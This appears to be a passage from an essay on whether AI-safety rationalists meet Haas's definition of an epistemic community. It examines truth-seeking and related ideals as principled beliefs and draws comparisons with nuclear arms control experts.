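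The ideal of taking arguments seriously is harder to defend in this way, because the Zizians, as Brennan describes them, followed it. They may not have checked their argument properly, but people caught up in a bad argument usually think they have. Brennan does not want rationalists to stop acting on their ideas, and credits the habit with their early warnings about COVID-19 and AI, but suggests that they consider "ethical injunctions", rules against acts such as murder that hold however good the argument for breaking them seems. Accuracy is part of the justification, since an argument for murder is much more likely to be mistaken than right. But people single out murder because they also care what happens to the victim. An argument for moving to Berkeley may be mistaken too, and nobody proposes an injunction against that.

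## Whether the ideals count as principled beliefs

Rationalists blame people for lying and for fooling themselves, which suggests that they see truth-seeking as a moral duty as well as a technique. Their belief in that duty may still not be a principled belief in Haas's sense. This matters because Haas did not think a shared way of weighing evidence was enough to make experts an epistemic community.

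Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found some 638 works that cited Haas's article. In these works, scholars rarely identified an epistemic community by all four elements of his definition. More often, they used the term for any group of experts who gave policy advice.

### What Haas meant by principled beliefs

Haas wrote that principled beliefs provide "a value-based rationale for the social action of community members". They have to be about what is good or right and explain why the members act together. In the ozone case, the duty to protect future generations is a principled belief, whereas a chemist's standards for a reliable measurement are notions of validity, which Haas lists separately.

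He distinguishes epistemic communities from other groups by asking which beliefs their members share:

| | Members share causal beliefs | Members do not share causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Members share principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **Members do not share principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and coalitions of officials |

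This grid leaves out notions of validity because, as Haas notes, members of any knowledge-based group may share them, and may even share a policy enterprise. If the only normative beliefs that rationalists who work on AI shared were about how to reason, they would look more like a discipline.

Haas thought that an epistemic community gets its ethical standards from its approach to the issue at hand, not from a professional code, such as a discipline's ban on inventing data. In his example, economists as a whole are a profession, but a group of Keynesians who work together on particular projects because of their shared views may be an epistemic community. Most rationalist norms, such as stating your opponent's view accurately, apply equally to every issue, so they would suit a professional code.

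Haas also considered two ideas that nearly describe the rationalists. The sociologists Burkart Holzner and John Marx had used "epistemic community" for people with a shared faith in the scientific method as a way of reaching the truth. Haas adopted a stricter definition, because people with that faith can still interpret ambiguous data differently. He also mentions "a shared commitment to the application and production of knowledge", a phrase that came up while he and his colleagues were preparing their volume and that would suit LessWrong well. He left it out of the formal definition, so he didn't require such a commitment, but he never said that it could not be a principled belief.

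Goldstein and Keohane (1993), in *Ideas and foreign policy*, defined principled beliefs more broadly, as normative ideas about what is right or wrong, just or unjust. "Slavery is wrong" and "lying is wrong" both qualify. Truth-seeking can therefore easily meet this definition if people hold it as a moral rule. Haas's definition is harder to meet because the rule must also give people a reason for their shared goals.

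### Truth-seeking as a standard of validity

The argument that truth-seeking fails Haas's test has three premises:

1. Truth-seeking is a way of judging claims, and it leaves open what anyone should protect.
2. People who share it support opposed policies on AI.
3. A principled belief has to give the members a reason for the policy they pursue together.

So truth-seeking belongs with the notions of validity.

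Rationalists disagree about AI policy. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. That November, Carlsmith, whose essays appear on LessWrong, announced he was leaving Open Philanthropy to work for Anthropic, a company that builds some of the most powerful AI systems, though he still thought there was a double-digit chance that such technology would destroy humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher, was already running a safety team there. Robin Hanson, who launched Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky, has long regarded advanced AIs as humanity's descendants and sees much less reason to hold them back.

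But people can share a principle and still disagree about policy, because they may disagree about the facts. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes a Cold War case. In 1962, the futurist Herman Kahn urged readers to think dispassionately about nuclear war, because rigorous analysis could save lives. He thought the United States could minimise the danger by making the best choices about its own weapons and defences. Some fellow strategists answered that choices which looked rational for one superpower could push the other into an arms race, or into a war that neither wanted. Kahn and his critics all wanted to reduce the danger, but disagreed about how. Yudkowsky and Carlsmith seem to be in a similar position. Both want humanity to survive, but they disagree about how much good a careful person can do inside an AI company.

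A better test is whether truth-seekers who agreed on all the facts could still want opposite policies. Suppose two of them agree that launching superintelligence today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that ten years of research would reduce this to 5%. They also agree that 1% of the people now alive would die in each of those years, and that anyone who survives until a successful launch can expect to live for over a thousand years. Launching today would give a person now alive a 90% chance of this long life, while waiting ten years would give them about an 86% chance (0.99¹⁰ × 0.95). Someone who counts only people alive now should therefore want to launch today, while someone who cares most about future generations should want to wait, because waiting raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 95%.

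These two people agree on every probability, so neither can accuse the other of reasoning badly about AI, and more research into the risk would not end their dispute. They need to decide whose lives count, and truth-seeking doesn't settle that question.

In practice, experts with the same training can also disagree over values. Dunlop cites a survey in which the policy preferences of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union depended partly on their country and on whether they were politically left or right.

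### Truth-seeking as a moral rule

Rules for judging claims can also be moral rules, contrary to the first premise. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that scientists share four norms. They should judge a claim without regard to who makes it, share their findings, keep personal gain from influencing their work, and examine every belief sceptically. Merton thought scientists obey these norms both because they help science work and because they believe them to be right, and he called them moral as well as technical prescriptions.

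The English mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He imagined a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe but talks himself out of his doubts, sends it to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford blamed the shipowner even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford said the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

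Many rationalists seem to agree with Clifford. Yudkowsky warned against seeing truth-seeking as a moral duty, but people in the community still treat dishonesty as morally wrong. When Sarah Constantin exaggerated for effect in her essay about lying, she apologised, which suggests she saw it as a wrong rather than a tactical mistake.

Haas gives examples of people who put their standards of evidence above their other commitments. C. Everett Koop, a US Surgeon General, personally opposed abortion but refused, under political pressure, to oppose it on medical grounds. A Catholic priest trained in carbon dating gave evidence against the claim that the Shroud of Turin was Christ's. Atmospheric scientists who worked for a company kept to their scientific beliefs against its immediate economic needs. It would be odd to call this mere technique, because these people could have served their church,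 cause or employer by bending the evidence, and presumably thought it would be wrong.

A company that talks itself into believing its new AI system is safe behaves like Clifford's shipowner, and someone who accepts Clifford's rule has a moral reason to object. But suppose a different shipowner knows his ship will probably sink and sends it out anyway. His belief fits the evidence, so he hasn't broken the rule, though he has done something worse. Geoffrey Hinton was in a milder version of this position when he told Bostrom that he expected governments to misuse the AI he was helping to create. He was candid about what he believed and why he carried on, so to object to what he was doing, a person has to care about the people it might harm.

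Truth-seeking could be the principled belief of a different campaign. For example, a network of statisticians might press journals to publish studies that fail to replicate earlier findings. They would want to improve what people believe, so a conviction that people ought to believe what is true would give them a reason for their policy. LessWrong's project of improving human reasoning is similar, and so are rationalist efforts to expose bad studies. In these cases, truth-seeking satisfies both Haas's definition and Goldstein and Keohane's. It fails Haas's definition only when the common enterprise is to prevent AI from harming people.

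### The other two ideals

Taking arguments seriously is arguably a moral principle, because people admire integrity and despise hypocrisy. It requires people to act on what they believe, but it has no content until they believe that something is worth protecting. That belief is the premise missing from the claim that this ideal leads to AI safety work by itself.

This ideal does correspond to another trait of epistemic communities in Haas's article. Their members tend to choose activities that closely reflect their principled beliefs, and to join groups that promote them. Haas observed that members of a profession, by contrast, seldom limit themselves to work that closely fits their values. A chemist who worries about the ozone layer, for example, may spend a career on paint. Someone who already has the principle and takes arguments seriously is more likely to change jobs because of it. So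 this ideal could help turn a scattered profession into an epistemic community, although it wouldn't supply the principle.

Intellectual challenge is the weakest candidate for a principled belief, because "this problem is fascinating" is not a belief about right and wrong. A person can find the five-and-ten problem absorbing without thinking that anyone else ought to work on it or that leaving it unsolved would be unjust.

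One could turn an interest in hard problems into a duty by saying that talented people ought to work on them instead of easy ones. John Wentworth's criticism of alignment researchers who choose easier problems sounds somewhat like this, but he thinks they should take on the hard ones because humanity's survival may depend on solving them. Without that reason, the duty would apply equally to number theory or to making AI more capable.

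In Haas's account, people who come mainly for the science can be allies of an epistemic community without being members. During efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, several groups of natural scientists allied themselves with an epistemic community of ecologists. They shared some of the ecologists' causal beliefs and policy concerns, but Haas did not count them as members because they did not share all of the community's normative and causal beliefs. A mathematician who works on alignment purely for the beauty of the problems would likewise be an ally, and might be a very useful one.

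### What the nuclear arms controllers shared

Nuclear arms control is a helpful comparison because its experts also had a distinctive style of reasoning. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American epistemic community developed the ideas that led to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. A forum post linking to the article says these scientists and strategists were in many ways similar to the effective altruism community. The arms control experts also resemble the rationalists. They relied on abstract models because no nuclear war had tested their theories, and Western experts who negotiated with the Soviet bloc often expected to convince the other side by logical argument.

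Their main idea was that defending yourself can make you less safe. Suppose one country could destroy most of its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack and stop the rest with its defences. It might be tempted to strike first. The enemy, expecting this, would have a reason to build more missiles or strike even sooner. The strategists used the word "stability" for the condition in which two countries can each retaliate after any attack and so have less reason to start a war.

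Cameron recalls that Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks", and that he and many other theorists saw strategic stability as its basic aim. The historian Benjamin Wilson, quoted in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, thinks that one could tell the history of arms control debates after 1960 largely as a set of arguments over which policies were stabilising.

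But stability describes how weapons affect incentives, so it is part of a causal belief and was not the value that motivated these thinkers. Schelling and Morton Halperin wanted arms control to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of the armed forces must now be to avert wars rather than win them.

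Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to President Eisenhower, said he came to the subject after directing the staff of a government study of defence. The work convinced him that no effort could really protect Americans in a global nuclear war, and that both they and the Russians would suffer terribly. His explanation combines a causal belief, that defence would fail, with concern for the people who would die on both sides, and he doesn't mention a love of analysis.

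They therefore shared the simple principle that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and people ought to prevent it, and they did not need to agree on much more. Adler describes the community as several factions with common ground against their rivals, and notes that scientists who generally favoured disarmament supported arms control as a temporary measure. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side as three distinct aims that negotiators have pursued. It argues that each offers a defensible way to reduce the chances of war, and that policymakers have often combined them.

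Kahn differed from the arms controllers mainly in his causal beliefs. He could have accepted the same principle, so it cannot be what separated them. This suggests that a principled belief can be one almost everyone would endorse, as long as it gives experts a reason to use what they know.

### Cross's broader concept

Cross (2013) argues in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that scholars have focused too narrowly on scientists when applying Haas's idea. Diplomats, judges and military officers can also form epistemic communities, because professionalism holds such groups together. Cross measures professionalism by how members are selected and trained, how often they meet and how good those meetings are, what professional norms they share, and how strong their common culture is. A group can be weak on some of these measures and still qualify as an epistemic community.

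Shared culture can affect what professionals are willing to do. Cross reports that when governments give senior European Union military officials firm instructions that would break a consensus, the officials often skip the meeting and send deputies to read out the instructions.

Rationalists would do well on several of these measures. They have workshops, group houses and a venue of their own, and many have read the same essays. Their ideals fit among the professional norms, which Cross says include procedures that help people reach agreement when they disagree on substance. These norms have not led rationalists to agree about halting AI, but they may explain why people on opposite sides still read and answer each other.

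Even so, Cross keeps shared principled beliefs as a separate requirement, along with the goal of improving human welfare. Under the broader concept, the rationalist ideals matter more to the community's strength, but they still aren't its reason for acting.

### Whether outsiders recognise the standards

An epistemic community also needs expertise that other people recognise. Haas let each community define its own tests of truth, and thought outsiders might accept that a community had such tests without being able to evaluate them. A minister who cannot check a chemist's measurements can still see that the chemist has a doctorate and publishes in journals.

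AI safety researchers often lack these signals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field built its own system for training and funding researchers and publishing their work, with much of the discussion on LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Even people who work on alignment professionally have to earn the trust of existing members to join the forum. This is very close to what Haas meant by internally defined criteria.

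There are good reasons to avoid peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Reviewers are overworked, and some have ChatGPT do their reviewing. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now post papers before review. But David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, heard weaker reasons when he asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. These reasons fit poorly with a belief that criticism corrects mistakes, since people who believe that should also want criticism from strangers.

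Outsiders have noticed. Some researchers in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI systems rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream research. Naomi Saphra, who works in that area at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of alignment to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion", though she also says that safety is now a very popular topic in universities. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, so its criticism of this world is not what its funding would lead one to expect.)

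According to Cross, Haas later treated peer-reviewed publication as necessary for validating a community's knowledge. Much of the work on LessWrong would not meet that standard. It would be fairer to ask whether competent people with no stake in the conclusion have tried to find mistakes in the work. Either way, poor recognition weakens the rationalists' claim to be an epistemic community, but it doesn't show that their ideals are unprincipled, because a group can sincerely seek the truth without convincing others that it has found it.

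### Human survival as the shared principle

The rationalists most plausibly fit Haas's definition if different beliefs play different roles. Their ideals unite the group and shape its methods, while concern for human survival gives members a reason to work on AI. The 2024 academic study of the field's documents similarly found that moral convictions were closely tied to claims to knowledge.

MIRI's history supports this division. When it made its research private in 2018, it gave up Merton's norm of sharing findings because it thought secrecy would reduce the risk to humanity.

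Truth-seeking still limits how members may pursue survival. Haas thought epistemic communities hold together partly because of shared aversions, including a reluctance to support policies on the basis of explanations they do not accept. Suppose a rationalist who wants to halt AI development meets a politician who would vote for a halt because of a false rumour about data centres. An ordinary lobbyist might leave the rumour alone, but the rationalist ought to correct it, even at the risk of losing the vote.

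Survival is a less precise principle than it sounds. The two truth-seekers who disagreed about when to launch superintelligence both wanted people to survive, but one meant the people alive now and the other meant humanity. Hanson might say that humanity survives through its artificial descendants. The arms controllers' factions suggest that a community can tolerate some of this vagueness, at least while its members agree on what to do next.

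The rationalists' causal beliefs may be a bigger problem for their claim to be one epistemic community. Most people who work on AI safety agree that misaligned AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about how hard alignment is and whether building powerful systems carefully reduces or increases the danger. If they share the principle but not the causal beliefs, they belong with interest groups and social movements in Haas's grid. They might instead be two rival epistemic communities, one seeking to halt AI development and the other to build AI safely. Dunlop describes European and American experts who interpreted the same evidence about growth hormones differently, and whose governments used their conclusions to justify opposite policies.

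Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs. If someone showed convincingly that superintelligent AI would be safe, people who worked on AI safety to help humanity survive would have no reason to continue. Their commitment to truth would require them to say so, but LessWrong could carry on with other subjects.
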